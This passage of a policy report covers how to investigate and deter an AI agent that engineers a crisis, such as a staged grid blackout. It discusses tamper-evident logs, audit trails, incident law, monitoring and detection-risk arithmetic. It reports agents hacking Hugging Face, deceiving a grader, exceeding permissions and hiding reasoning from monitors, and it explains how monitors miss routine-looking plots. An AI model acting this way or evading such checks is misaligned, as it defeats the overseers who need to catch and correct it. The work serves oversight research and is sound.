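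There are also practical objections to a board. It would need people who understand power grids as well as people who can investigate AI models, and AI companies pay AI investigators far more than governments do. Its investigations would be slow, since NTSB reports often take a year or more. The Decoder reports that METR expects a full investigation of an AI agent's behaviour to take weeks or months, though a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner. Political pressure could also damage the board's independence. In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the members of the US Cyber Safety Review Board, which lacked subpoena power, while they were studying Chinese intrusions into American telephone companies.

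These are reasons to design a board carefully, but they don't make the operator or the developer a better judge of its own case. In a sensible division of work, the operator would contain the damage and save the evidence, and the developer would rerun the model with the board's staff present. The board would then decide what to conclude and publish any disagreement among its members. The board would still depend on the operator for the first few hours, when logs are easiest to lose or alter.

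## Keeping logs and audit trails that investigators can trust

Investigators of the power cut can use only records that someone decided to keep before it happened. If the grid company never stored the forecasts its agent read, no court order can recover them, and investigators may never learn whether the agent expected an overload.

Li, Li and Li (2026), in *Defensible Design for OpenClaw*, argue that an agent should leave traces of what it saw, how it reached its decision, what authority it used and which outside components influenced it. Without traces of the decision, they point out, it is hard to tell an agent that obeyed an instruction hidden in a web page from one that misunderstood its job. For the maintenance agent, the list might look like this:

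| Record | What it would help to establish | Who would usually hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs, such as instructions, files and forecasts | What the agent had been told about demand on the hot day | The grid company |
| Tool calls and their results | Which lines it took out, and when | The grid company |
| Permissions and approvals | Whether anyone had authorised the change | The grid company |
| Identity of the agent and its operator | Whether this agent acted, or another copy, or a person with its password | The grid company and the model's provider |
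| Model version and settings | Which model to rerun | The provider |
| Reasoning text | Possible motives to test | The provider, which may give the company only a summary |
| Effects on outside systems | What happened on the grid | Substations, neighbouring grids and other companies |

If the company runs a downloaded model on its own machines, it holds nearly all of these records itself. The neighbouring grids' recordings are then especially valuable because neither the agent nor its owner can edit them, but they show only that the lines went out of service.

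Identity is often the weakest part of the record. Each agent needs its own login, which OpenAI's test agents did not have before July 2026. The record should also link the agent to whoever gave it authority, but Sardianos, Pla and colleagues (2026) note in *HANSARD* that no identity standard in real use traces an agent's authority back to a person.

### A hash chain with three entries

The grid company could keep all these records and still edit them after the blackout. A tamper-evident log lets other people discover such edits. Most designs rely on hashes, which are short codes that a computer calculates from text. Changing one letter of the text produces a completely different hash, and with a good modern method, nobody knows a practical way to write a second text with the same hash.

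In a hash chain, the computer calculates each entry's hash from the entry's own text and the hash of the entry before it. Here is a chain of three entries, with invented hashes much shorter than real ones:

| Entry | Text | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:00 Agent reads forecast for Tuesday | none | 7c1e |
| 2 | 09:04 Agent books line A out for Tuesday | 7c1e | a94b |
| 3 | 09:05 Agent books line B out for Tuesday | a94b | 03fd |

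If somebody later changes "Tuesday" to "Thursday" in entry 2, anyone who recalculates that entry's hash will get, say, 5e20, but entry 3 will still contain the original hash, a94b. The mismatch shows that somebody has changed the log. Deleting entry 2 would also leave a mismatch, since entry 3 would contain the hash of an entry that no longer exists.

A forger who controls the whole log can get around this by changing entry 2 and then recalculating every hash after it. The new chain is consistent but ends in a different hash, perhaps b7d2. To catch this, somebody outside the company must already have a copy of the original final hash, 03fd. Depositing hashes with an outsider is called anchoring. The outsider could be a regulator, a commercial timestamping service or a public website. The outsider learns nothing about the company's business from the hash, but can later use it to show that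 the forged log is not the one the company had when it deposited the hash.

An independent copy of the whole log is better than a hash, which can show that the text has changed but can't restore it. Each copy has to leave the company's control quickly, because a forger can still rewrite any entries added since the last one was sent out.

### Entries that were false from the start

A hash chain protects a false entry as well as a true one. If the agent reads the forecast but the log records "no forecast received", the chain will preserve that false entry. A hash chain would not have exposed the falsified passages in the Hugging Face transcripts if they were already false when the system first stored them. It also can't reveal an act that nobody recorded, such as a schedule change that an agent makes through a forgotten maintenance login the log does not cover.

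The recorder should therefore be outside the agent's reach. The agent should not write its own log, run on the same machine as the recorder or have the recorder's password. Ideally, every command to the scheduling system must pass through the recorder, so that the agent cannot send one without leaving an entry. This still misses commands sent by any route that nobody thought to put behind the recorder, and an intruder who takes over the recorder can add false entries from then on.

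### Agent Flight Recorder and its tests

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, built a working prototype of such a log. For each action, the prototype stores the command the model proposed, the automatic checks the system ran on it, any human approval, the command that actually ran, and its effects. It also stores the sources the agent consulted, the software versions in use, and which other agent, if any, handed over the job.

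The prototype groups the records into batches, typically of 100. It combines their hashes in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until one hash is left for the whole batch. To prove that a record belongs to the batch, the company needs to show only that record and seven hashes, because seven rounds of pairing are enough for up to 128 records. The company could prove what its agent did at 09:05 without giving a court the other 99 records.

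The batch hashes form a chain of their own, and the system deposits each one on a public blockchain, a ledger that many independent computers maintain. To test the protection, Bindschaedler and colleagues tampered with an artificial log of 10,000 entries, trying each kind of change at ten places. They repeated the tests with more and more of the protection switched on:

| Protection | Edited entry | Deleted entry | Swapped entries | Rival version of the log |
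|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain log | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Hash chain | 90% | 90% | 100% | 0% |
| Chain and batches | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Chain, batches and blockchain | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The hash chain alone missed changes to the last entry, because no later entry contains its hash. The rival version was a second, internally consistent history, like the recalculated chain in the three-entry example, and was detected only through the hashes on the blockchain. These scores mostly confirm that the mathematics works as designed, so they are less impressive than they look. Investigators have a harder problem in establishing whether the entries were true and complete, and the prototype does not try to guarantee that every event reaches the recorder.

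The protection added little time or storage. Each entry took about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes, compared with 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for a plain log. Depositing the hashes for 100,000 entries in batches of 100 would cost a projected $2.30 on a low-cost network built on top of Ethereum, or $6,885 on Ethereum itself. At one action per second, a forger could still rewrite up to the last 100 seconds of entries. Batches of 1,000 would cut the cost on the low-cost network to 23 cents but lengthen that window to about 17 minutes.

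A grid company probably doesn't need a blockchain, because its regulator could hold its hashes. Bindschaedler and colleagues themselves think a blockchain is worthwhile mainly when the parties to a dispute have not agreed beforehand on a neutral third party.

The researchers also planted failures in artificial logs and tried to find them. When they looked for the automatic check on a destructive command, a keyword search of the plain log returned 79 matches, only one of them correct. A search of the structured records returned only the correct one. That difference would matter to an investigator with a deadline, but the researchers wrote both the failures and the searches, and they compared their system with a very basic log.

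The recorder leaves out the model's reasoning text, for reasons that Bindschaedler and colleagues say include privacy, intellectual property and provider contracts that may forbid storing it. This is defensible if investigators need to know who approved a command. But it would badly weaken an inquiry into whether the maintenance agent wanted a blackout, because the log would show both bookings and none of the reasoning before them.

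### HANSARD and the dishonest recorder

HANSARD is a more ambitious design that nobody has yet built or tested. Sardianos and colleagues start from the problem that the suspects produce the record. They assume that an agent may expect an investigation and write innocent-sounding explanations in advance, and that part of the logging system may be helping the culprit.

Before any agent starts work, the company would publish a signed statement of what it will record and which routes it knows it can't watch. If a record were missing after a crisis, investigators could tell whether the company had promised to keep it. This would help in disputes like the one over L3Harris's network logs.

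Sardianos and colleagues propose that separate programs, not AI agents, record activity at five points: when an agent calls a model, uses a tool, messages another agent, writes to its memory or delegates a job. The programs would number the entries at each point, so if entry 41 follows entry 39, an entry is missing. But a dishonest recorder could omit an event without leaving a gap in the numbers. They accept that nobody can defeat such a recorder from inside one organisation, so they propose that other organisations keep logs too. If the grid company's log contains no message to a contractor at 09:05, but the contractor's log shows that one arrived, investigators know that one of the logs is wrong.

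HANSARD would store an agent's explanation of its own behaviour but would not treat it as evidence of what caused that behaviour. This seems better than leaving the explanation out, because investigators can still use it to find possible causes to test.

Sardianos and colleagues would also limit what investigators may claim from each kind of evidence:

- A plausible story pieced together from the trace can suggest theories but proves nothing.
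- A sealed log, with proof that nobody altered it and that no numbered entries are missing, can support a description of what happened.
- Reruns that change one thing at a time can support a claim about cause.
- Only agreement between independent recorders in different organisations can support naming a responsible person or company.

These limits may be too strict. Courts convict people on a single company's records when other evidence supports them, and many investigations will never have a second recorder. But the limits are a useful warning about the invented record of a plan in the last section, which only the grid company held.

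Agent Flight Recorder is a small working system, but it depends on the recorder being trustworthy and capturing everything. HANSARD addresses the problem of an untrustworthy recorder, but it exists only as a design, and Sardianos and colleagues say they don't know whether a busy company could afford it.

### Harm spread over many agents

Even with an accurate and complete log, investigators may find nobody to blame. Suppose three agents share the maintenance work, and each will take the second line out of service if it sees that the others have not. Agent A does it and the region loses power. Investigators rerun the day without A, but B takes out the line instead and the blackout still happens. It also happens if they remove only B or only C. If investigators blame an agent only when the harm would not have happened without it, they will clear all three.

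Sardianos and colleagues call it "attribution laundering" when someone arranges this on purpose. They propose a measure that compares removing all the agents with removing them one at a time. Let *v* be the amount by which removing an agent, or a group of agents, lowers the probability of the harm. Then

$$\rho = \frac{v(\text{all}) - v(A) - v(B) - v(C)}{v(\text{all})}$$

In the example, removing all three agents prevents the blackout and removing any one does nothing, so

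$$\rho = \frac{1 - 0 - 0 - 0}{1} = 1$$

If agent A had caused the blackout with no substitute waiting, *ρ* would be 0. If the blackout had needed all three agents, removing any one would have prevented it, and *ρ* would be (1 − 3)/1, or −2. A value near 1 therefore means that the group caused harm that removing just one agent would not have prevented.

To find out which agent acted, investigators rerun the day again, but force B and C to do nothing, as they really did. Removing A now prevents the blackout, so A caused it. HANSARD would report this result along with the number of other agents whose behavior investigators had to fix, in this case two.

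HANSARD would also share out responsibility using a standard formula from game theory. By my reading of the formula this would be misleading here.

It would give each agent a one-third share even though B and C never touched the schedule, so the shares don't establish guilt.

Ordinary backup arrangements produce the same pattern. If a company runs three interchangeable agents so that work continues when one breaks, *ρ* would be just as high. Removing any one of the hundreds of agents that attacked Hugging Face would probably have made no difference, but nobody has reported that the agents divided the work to avoid blame. The method also requires rerunning the agents, which may be impossible if a provider has changed or withdrawn the model.

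### The Consolidated Audit Trail

American stock markets already have a record-keeping system roughly like the one HANSARD calls for, in which many companies report the same events to an outsider. The SEC proposed it within weeks of the May 2010 flash crash. According to InvestmentNews' *SEC proposes uniform 'audit trail'*, the agency's chair, Mary Schapiro, said it would give regulators, in real time, most of the data needed to reconstruct such a crash, and the rest within days.

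The investigation of the crash had shown how badly regulators needed a consolidated audit trail. The SEC's *Consolidated Audit Trail* (2012), the rule that ordered the new system, explains that staff tried to combine the existing audit trails to see which orders had been waiting at each moment. They could not remove duplicate orders or put events from different sources in a reliable sequence. They eventually used more than 5.3 billion records from four exchanges, which took nearly five months and covered an estimated 90% of the day's trades and orders. The old trails also generally identified the broker but not the customer, so one person trading through several brokers could look like several people.

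The Consolidated Audit Trail, or CAT, follows each order for shares or options from the moment a customer places it. Brokers and exchanges report when they receive, pass on, change, cancel or execute the order, and the system links their reports into one history. Because the CAT includes cancelled orders, regulators can use it to look for spoofing, in which traders place orders they intend to cancel. When one firm reports sending an order and another doesn't report receiving it, the unmatched record suggests that somebody made a mistake or left something out.

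Even so, the CAT would have missed much of what mattered in the 2010 flash crash. Waddell & Reed's sale and Sarao's spoofing were both in E-mini futures, which the CAT doesn't cover. And although it records what happened to an order, it doesn't record why a person or program placed it.

The Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) took 14 years to finish. The SEC approved the detailed plan in 2016, and the exchanges reported in July 2024 that the system was fully running. In 2016 the SEC had expected it to cost about $55.8 million a year, but the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) puts the original 2025 budget at over $248 million and the 2026 budget at about $156 million. The planners had expected about 14.6 trillion records a year, but the CAT received 154 trillion in 2024. At that volume, the 2025 budget works out to only about $1.60 per million records,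 so the expense comes almost entirely from the number of records.

XBRL International's *SEC pushes ahead with cost reductions to consolidated audit trail* (2026) reports that the cost-saving changes approved in March included keeping data for a shorter time.

Privacy has been as contentious as cost. The original plan would have put customers' names, addresses and dates of birth in one database. SIFMA, the securities industry's lobby group, says in *It’s Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT* that it complained about the risks for many years. Opponents also sued, and one case challenged the SEC's authority to require the system at all. The SEC has since removed the personal details. The CAT now gives each customer a code, and a regulator who wants the customer's name has to ask the broker.

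A central log could give each AI agent a permanent code, and the agent's operator could keep the names and business details until an investigator had grounds to ask for them. The investigator would lose some time and would depend on the operator still having the information.

On 20 November 2026, the SEC proposed to take direct control of the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) from the 29 exchanges and other self-regulatory bodies that own it, and to fund it with money from Congress. National Law Review's *Letting the CAT in* says firms must keep reporting as before while the proposal is pending. The public will have 60 days to comment after the proposal is officially published, according to Newsfile's *SEC Issues Proposal to Restructure the Consolidated Audit Trail* (2026), a copy of the agency's announcement.

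### What the law requires

No law requires anything like the CAT for AI agents. The closest is the European Union's AI Act of 2024, which requires makers of high-risk AI systems to build them to record events automatically. Makers and the organisations that use these systems must keep the logs they control for at least six months. The Act does not require hash chains or any other particular protection against tampering.

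Makers must also report serious incidents within 15 days of learning about them, or within two days if critical infrastructure suffers serious and irreversible disruption. Before telling the authorities, they must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later investigation of the causes. That rule could save a lot of evidence. But makers only have to report once someone finds that the AI caused the incident, or was reasonably likely to have caused it, and a successful engineered crisis would look as though it had nothing to do with an AI.

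Most of this is not yet in force. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates. Makers' duty to report incidents should in practice start on the same dates, since it applies only to high-risk systems. Even then, these duties might not apply to the maintenance agent. In electricity supply, the high-risk category covers AI used as a safety component, and a company could argue that a program for planning repairs is not one.

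European law already separately requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to document and report serious incidents. Investigators could learn about the model from these reports, but they would still need the grid company's record of what its agent did.

California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the models that use the most computing power to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. They have 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Critical safety incidents include a loss of control that kills or injures someone. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, if that materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives large developers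 72 hours to report.

These state laws could give investigators an early warning and the name of a developer to question. But a report can be a short description, and neither law requires a company that only uses an agent to log what the agent did. After the imagined power cut, an American investigator might get more from older rules. Grid-security standards require operators to keep certain security logs, such as logins to important control systems, for 90 days. A company that expects a lawsuit must also preserve relevant records, but this doesn't restore any it has already deleted.

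Sardianos and colleagues object that the European rules assume one operator with its own logs, but an agent's work may pass through several companies, none of which holds the whole record. They also consider keeping logs for six months short compared with how long intruders can stay hidden and how long lawsuits take. Six months is even less adequate when an AI engineers a crisis to gain influence, because the evidence of its plan might date from long before the crisis and the benefit might come long after it.

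### The costs of keeping records

A list of an agent's actions takes little storage space. At 512 bytes each, the roughly 17,600 actions of the Hugging Face intruder would fill about 9 megabytes. The text an agent reads and writes takes far more space, but investigators need it to understand why the agent acted. Saving everything needed to rerun the agent, including copies of its files, takes even more.

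That text can also contain customers' details, employees' messages and anything else the agent came across. Agent Flight Recorder encrypts each entry with its own key, so a company can open three entries for an auditor and keep a thousand others closed. However, a court could demand the key for a whole batch, which opens every entry in it. Destroying the keys erases personal data while leaving the hashes in place, but it also erases the evidence.

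Companies will also want to protect trade secrets, such as the instructions they give their agents. Under HANSARD, they would publish hashes continuously and hand over the contents only when the law required it. Hashes are small enough for a company to keep for decades, but if it deletes the log after six months, the hashes will prove only that a log once existed.

Attackers can also exploit logs. Li and colleagues warn that logs can leak passwords and access keys, which would give an intruder, or the agent itself, a way into other systems. An attacker can get misleading text into a log by putting it in a web page the agent will read. If investigators then use an AI to analyse the log, as Hugging Face did, that text might contain instructions to that AI. Recorders should strip out passwords before storing anything, and investigators should have their AI tools treat everything in a log as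 untrusted.

A grid company could reasonably keep records of its AI agent's actions, approvals and model versions for several years, and the full text for about a year. It should also automatically stop deleting logs after any serious outage. If an employee has to do this, the logs are most likely to be lost after a blackout that everyone assumes was an accident.

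## Monitoring AI systems while they act

Monitoring means checking an AI system while it runs, or soon afterwards, in order to intervene. It might prevent a power cut, whereas records help investigators after one. Agents produce far more text than people can read, so the monitor is usually a second AI model that alerts a person when something looks wrong. It can check the agent's actions, its reasoning text, or the effects on outside systems.

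### What each monitor would see

In the imagined power cut, an action monitor would record the maintenance agent booking two lines out of service. The agent has permission to make both bookings, so a monitor that checked each one separately would probably not flag either. A monitor that compared both bookings with the demand forecast might raise an alert, but it would raise the same alert if the agent had misread a date. Action monitoring would work much better against a cruder plot, in which the agent used somebody else's login or switched off an alarm.

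OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report on the company's most capable released model, similarly describes tests suggesting that actions alone would reveal many kinds of highly destructive behaviour. Subtler misbehaviour is harder to separate from honest mistakes. If a model does badly at safety research, for example, its actions may not show whether it was trying.

Monitoring an agent's reasoning text offers the best chance of detecting a motive before the agent acts. If the agent wrote on Monday that a blackout would give it control of the switches, engineers could cancel Tuesday's work. Reasoning text may also provide the only warning that an agent has decided to withhold a forecast, because staying silent leaves no command to detect. But the agent might write only that doing the work in one visit would save the crew a trip, or it might not write down its reasons.

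A monitor of effects would watch the grid itself. Once lines start to fail, it is too late to intervene, as the Iberian grid's collapse in 27 seconds shows. An ordinary failure would also look the same as a deliberate one. Predicting effects is more useful. Grid engineers routinely calculate whether the network could survive losing one more line. If they ran that calculation on the agent's schedule, they would reject it whether the agent intended a blackout or had misread a date. They would prevent the blackout but would not learn why the agent chose that schedule.

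### A thousand false alarms a day

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer's customers start one million agent runs a day, and that in one of them an agent is setting up a crisis. The monitor flags 90% of harmful runs and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. Each day it produces, on average,

$$999{,}999 \times 0.001 \approx 1{,}000 \text{ false alerts}, \qquad 1 \times 0.9 = 0.9 \text{ true alerts}$$

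Although the monitor correctly clears 99.9% of harmless runs, only about one alert in 1,100 is genuine. This is because the probability of a plot is one in a million before an alert, and an alert makes it only 900 times more likely.

If each alert takes 15 minutes to check, the developer needs about 31 full-time reviewers. Each would see a genuine alert roughly once every 35 working days, and might by then be used to dismissing alerts. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports a similar problem with a different kind of alert. The company's automated monitors flagged flawed training tasks, but human reviewers sometimes dismissed the flags as false positives and left the tasks in use for longer than they should have.

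A second check helps a lot if it fails for different reasons than the first. If it also catches 90% of harmful runs and wrongly passes on only 1% of the false alerts, about 10 false alerts and 0.8 true ones remain each day. A calculation about the grid would be a good second check, and a better one than a second AI model reading the same transcript, because the same misleading text could fool both models.

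OpenAI has published alert rates from a test that used 54,218 of its past internal coding tasks. GPT-6 Astra redid the last step of each task while another model simulated the tools, and a monitor graded any misbehaviour from 0 to 4. The monitor gave 34 tasks (0.063%) a grade of 3 or higher, which would be about 630 alerts in a million runs.

Many of these alerts may have been correct. In one case, Astra took a secret access key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. In another, it gave an automated helper wider permissions than the job needed. But all 34 would be false alarms for somebody looking for an engineered crisis, because the monitor graded none of them as part of a broader plan. OpenAI reserves grade 4 for such plans, and says the grade has come up only as a false positive or in artificial tests of the monitor.

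The monitor raised no grade 4 alerts in 54,218 tasks, which is encouraging, but the true rate could still be as high as about 55 per million. This result also doesn't show what share of real plots the monitor would catch, since it has never been given one outside a test. The 90% detection rate in the example may therefore be too high.

### Reading a random sample

A company could instead pick a few runs at random and read them closely. If it reads 1% of runs, it has a 1% chance of reading the only harmful one. But if 700 runs are harmful, roughly the number of OpenAI agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face, the chance of reading at least one is

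$$1 - 0.99^{700} \approx 0.9991$$

or just over 99.9%. This helps only if the reviewers recognise what they are reading. The table shows how much the result changes if they recognise one harmful run in ten:

| Harmful runs | Chance of exposure if reviewers recognise every one | Chance if they recognise one in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 10% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 700 | 99.9% | 50% |

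Even the last column may be too optimistic, because it treats the runs as independent. Copies of one model tend to explain themselves in similar ways, so reviewers who misread one transcript may misread all of them. Reviewing transcripts is also a lot of work. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI's tests launched tens of thousands of agents, so a 1% sample would have contained hundreds of transcripts. The transcripts they studied were all extremely long.

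A scheme that needs many agents is therefore much easier to expose than one small act. The agents also have to coordinate, and somebody may find their messages. The maintenance agent needs only two bookings in a single run, and a random sample would almost certainly miss them. If copies of the model tried the same thing at a hundred companies, catching at least one would be far more likely.

Reviewing a sample of transcripts usually exposes an act only after it has happened. Before July 2026, Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests in real time, but for most it ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. Anthropic began the investigation that uncovered three break-ins by its models only after OpenAI had disclosed its own.

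### The monitoring OpenAI was not running

OpenAI already had monitors that read its models' reasoning text. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), which OpenAI published with the technical report in August, says that these monitors covered many of the company's most advanced training runs and most of its staff's use of coding agents. The hacking tests that led to the break-in were among OpenAI's most dangerous experiments, but they had some of its weakest oversight, because the monitors did not run on them and OpenAI had switched off other safeguards for them.

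OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. In its technical report, OpenAI describes them as highly explicit about their attempts to deceive the program that would grade their work.

But OpenAI made the estimate itself, and Wijk and colleagues were not asked to check the claims in its report. OpenAI had also used hindsight to make its monitors better at spotting this kind of behaviour in its review of past runs. If its current monitors benefited from that work, the estimate is a better guide to a repeat of the same attack than to a new one. An alert one day earlier might also have come too late for the Modal customer, whose program the agents took over on 9 July, two days before the breach.

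Staff had missed the significance of several earlier signals. The internal team that noticed agents using the software server as a message board in late May also saw agents on the internet when they should not have been. The 27 June alarm was for a port sweep, in which a program tries many network connections to see which are open. Staff let the hacking test continue after that alarm. Hacking may have looked normal during a hacking test.

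Staff investigated the outage on 5 July and rebuilt the server, and the tests resumed on 7 July. According to OpenAI, the leaders handling the response did not know about the message board or understand why the agents' messages mattered, although people elsewhere in the company had seen the messages. Agents were back on the internet just after midnight on 8 July.

The technical report says some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while the accompanying post says they "should have". The stronger wording seems right. The alerts on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July all came from the effects of the agents' actions: a port sweep, a crashed server and unusual requests involving logins. A monitor that read the agents' reasoning could have shown what they were trying to do, but somebody would still have had to stop the test.

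### What the developers have changed

OpenAI now requires reasoning monitors whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in training or testing. For Astra, the requirement covers all tool use, including when customers use the model. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor finding something worrying, and the most serious alerts page somebody at any hour. If staff cannot confirm within 30 minutes of being paged that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work.

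That rule reverses the presumption of 27 June, but the two half-hours could still add up to an hour, and the Hugging Face intruder took about 320 actions in its busiest hour. OpenAI says it is building a way to stop tests automatically if nobody responds.

Anthropic has built a monitor that looks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it detects either, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. It would not be much use against an authorised maintenance booking, which involves neither. Some outside organisations test Anthropic's unreleased models with reduced safeguards, and Anthropic has asked them to monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network activity continuously. They are supposed to tell the monitor what the exercise allows. A grid company could likewise tell its monitor that the agent must never take both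 lines out at once.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warns customers that the new monitoring will sometimes interrupt legitimate work. In ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, users may have to review a suspicious action before the agent continues. If a company has built Astra into its own software, the task stops instead. An interruption could be dangerous for a grid company if the agent was about to put a line back into service. A reviewer might also approve "book line B out on Tuesday" because it looks routine.

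These are the companies' own accounts of very new systems, and parts of them are still plans.

### When the reasoning text reveals less

In September 2026, OpenAI acknowledged that its newest model's reasoning text had become less dependable. According to its *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information. Gizmodo points out that several OpenAI researchers co-wrote a 2025 paper that called such text a valuable but "fragile" way to oversee AI agents.

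Reading the actions as well does not fully solve the problem. According to the system card quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, monitors that saw everything also did significantly worse on Astra than on Sol for most output lengths.

Astra can also do much more than earlier models without writing any reasoning. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides reasoning in ordinary-looking text, so it thinks the danger may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. A long hacking campaign probably needs a lot of reasoning, but putting two lines on the same date may not.

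OpenAI doesn't know why this happened. The most obvious possible cause is training that rewards or punishes the reasoning text, since a model could then learn to write whatever scores well. OpenAI is fairly confident that it did not train its models this way to any significant extent. Anthropic did so by accident in a fraction of its training runs and has since added technical protections.

OpenAI responds to this worry that monitoring is only one layer of protection, and that training the model to behave well matters most. It notes that most of the worrying results came from tests in which it told Astra to evade the monitors. It also has evidence of Astra's better behaviour that doesn't depend on reasoning text. In a test that left forbidden systems within reach, Astra never tried to access them, while GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 56% of runs.

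The system card also reports less reassuring results from simulated hacking exercises run by Britain's AI Security Institute. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more clearly ruled it out. Astra often considered that the exercise might be simulated, so these rates may not apply to real systems.

Using several layers is sensible. If three layers each miss one plot in ten and their failures are unrelated, together they will miss only one in a thousand. But these layers overlap, so they would probably miss more. For example, OpenAI's evidence that Astra behaves better includes the 34 serious flags it received in the simulated coding tasks, against 73 for Sol. The monitor that raised those flags reads the models' reasoning text, so some of the improvement could come from Astra revealing less in its reasoning.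 OpenAI expects that similar declines in how much future models reveal would soon leave it much less confident of detecting many kinds of misbehaviour.

### The developer sees the agent, and the grid sees the effect

If reasoning text becomes less informative, monitors will have to rely more on actions and their effects, but often one company sees the actions and another sees the effects. The developer of the maintenance agent's model can read the agent's commands, but may not know that both lines supply the same region. The grid company's engineers know that, but may never see the agent's full reasoning. Similarly, a bank can see its losses, while the developer can see what the trading agent wrote.

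Few arrangements exist for combining an AI developer's records with those of the affected organization. OpenAI and Hugging Face connected their records only when OpenAI asked for some stolen credentials to be cancelled, and both were technology companies whose security teams were already investigating a break-in. After a blackout that looked like an accident, the grid company would have no obvious reason to call an AI developer. A developer with a worrying alert might not know whom to call at the grid company, or whether its contract allowed it to share a customer's data.

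Joining the records could make a useless alert valuable. In the earlier example, the developer had 1,000 false alerts a day. Suppose that one in 10,000 of its runs has access to this grid company's systems. If false alerts are spread evenly across runs, those runs produce 0.1 false alerts a day, so the chance of one on the day before a blackout is about one in ten. If the monitor really catches 90% of plots, an alert that day would be roughly nine times as likely if the agent had planned the blackout than if it had not.

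To use the developer's monitoring, the grid company would need a contact at the developer and a way to identify its own agents' runs. It could then ask whether any monitor had flagged those runs in the days before the blackout, and the developer could answer without revealing anything about other customers.

Existing legal powers are a poor substitute for monitoring. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* notes that Europe's reporting rules may not cover the unreleased model that did most of the damage. Axios reports that Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena in August, but by then OpenAI had publicly admitted that its agents were responsible. If everyone took a blackout for an accident, the officials investigating it would have no reason to subpoena an AI company.

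## Estimating whether the risk of detection would deter an AI

Good logs and monitors might discourage an AI system from engineering a crisis, as well as help people catch it afterwards. Whether they deter the AI depends on its detection risk, *q*, which is the probability that people notice that the act is suspicious, trace it to the AI and act on what they find. All three have to happen, so *q* is the product of three probabilities.

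Suppose, with invented numbers, that the maintenance agent is considering the power cut. There is a 90% chance that investigators will find the blackout suspicious, a 30% chance that they will then trace it to the agent, and an 80% chance that the company will then act, for example by shutting the agent down. The detection risk is

$$q = 0.9 \times 0.3 \times 0.8 = 0.216$$

or about 22%. Now let *G* be what the agent gains if it gets away with the act and *L* what it loses if it doesn't, both measured by whatever result the agent pursues. On average, an attempt is worth (1 − *q*)*G* − *qL*, which is less than nothing when

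$$q > \frac{G}{G + L}$$

If the agent would lose four times what it could gain, the threshold is 0.20. The detection risk is just above that, so an agent that calculated this way would leave the lines alone. If it would lose only three times as much, the threshold would be 0.25 and it would go ahead.

*q* is low mainly because tracing is unlikely. Making suspicion certain would raise *q* only from 0.22 to 0.24, and making the company certain to act would instead raise it to 0.27. Doubling the chance of tracing, from 30% to 60%, would double *q* to 0.43. That would deter the agent even if it stood to lose only a third more than it could gain.

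But 90% is a high estimate of the chance of suspicion for a blackout that looks like an accident. If the chance were 20%, *q* would be about 5%, and doubling the chance of tracing would still leave it below 10%. The company would then do better to check its AI agents after every serious outage, whether or not anybody suspected them.

An agent might also need several crises before people gave it much authority. If it made five independent attempts, the chance that people would catch it at least once would be

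$$1 - (1 - 0.216)^5 \approx 0.70$$

or about 70%. Real attempts would not be independent. After a second strange blackout, investigators would probably look harder at the first, which raises the risk. On the other hand, a method that nobody noticed once may well go unnoticed again.

### What the calculation takes for granted

The calculation assumes that an AI weighs gains against losses, and current models do so unreliably. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tested twelve models by having them choose a toner cartridge supplier for an imaginary company. A new state regulation required the company to use a certified supplier. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200, and the cheapest uncertified one charged $2,800. When the instructions stated the rule but no penalty, ten of the models obeyed it every time.

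The researchers then added that an audit was unlikely and that the fine was $2,400. Seven of the twelve models obeyed the rule less often, even though a small risk of a fine should deter slightly better than no risk. Gemini 3 Flash went from 100% compliance to 34%. Okamoto and colleagues compare this to a study of daycare centres, in which parents collected their children late more often after the centres introduced a fine, apparently because they saw it as a price they could pay. Telling an AI exactly how likely it is to get caught could therefore backfire.

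Five models still obeyed every time, and they seem to have treated the rule as binding. That is better than deterrence, because it doesn't depend on anyone catching them. (The fine would also have fallen on the company, so the experiment says little about how an AI would treat a loss of its own.)

Some agents weigh an action's likely benefit against its risk. During the attack on Hugging Face, one of OpenAI's agents considered an experiment on the program that would score its work. According to Wijk and colleagues, it dropped the idea after reasoning that the experiment would help in fewer than 5% of cases and might spoil its own task in more than 20%.

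The AI also has to know or estimate *q*. OpenAI's agents overestimated one part of their risk. After reading a published paper about the test, they concluded that the scorer would check how they had got their answers, but OpenAI had built no such check. Published accounts of investigations could similarly affect what later models believe. Being unsure about *q* does not necessarily make an AI bolder. If it thinks 5% and 50% are equally likely, its average estimate is 27.5%, which is still above the 20% threshold.

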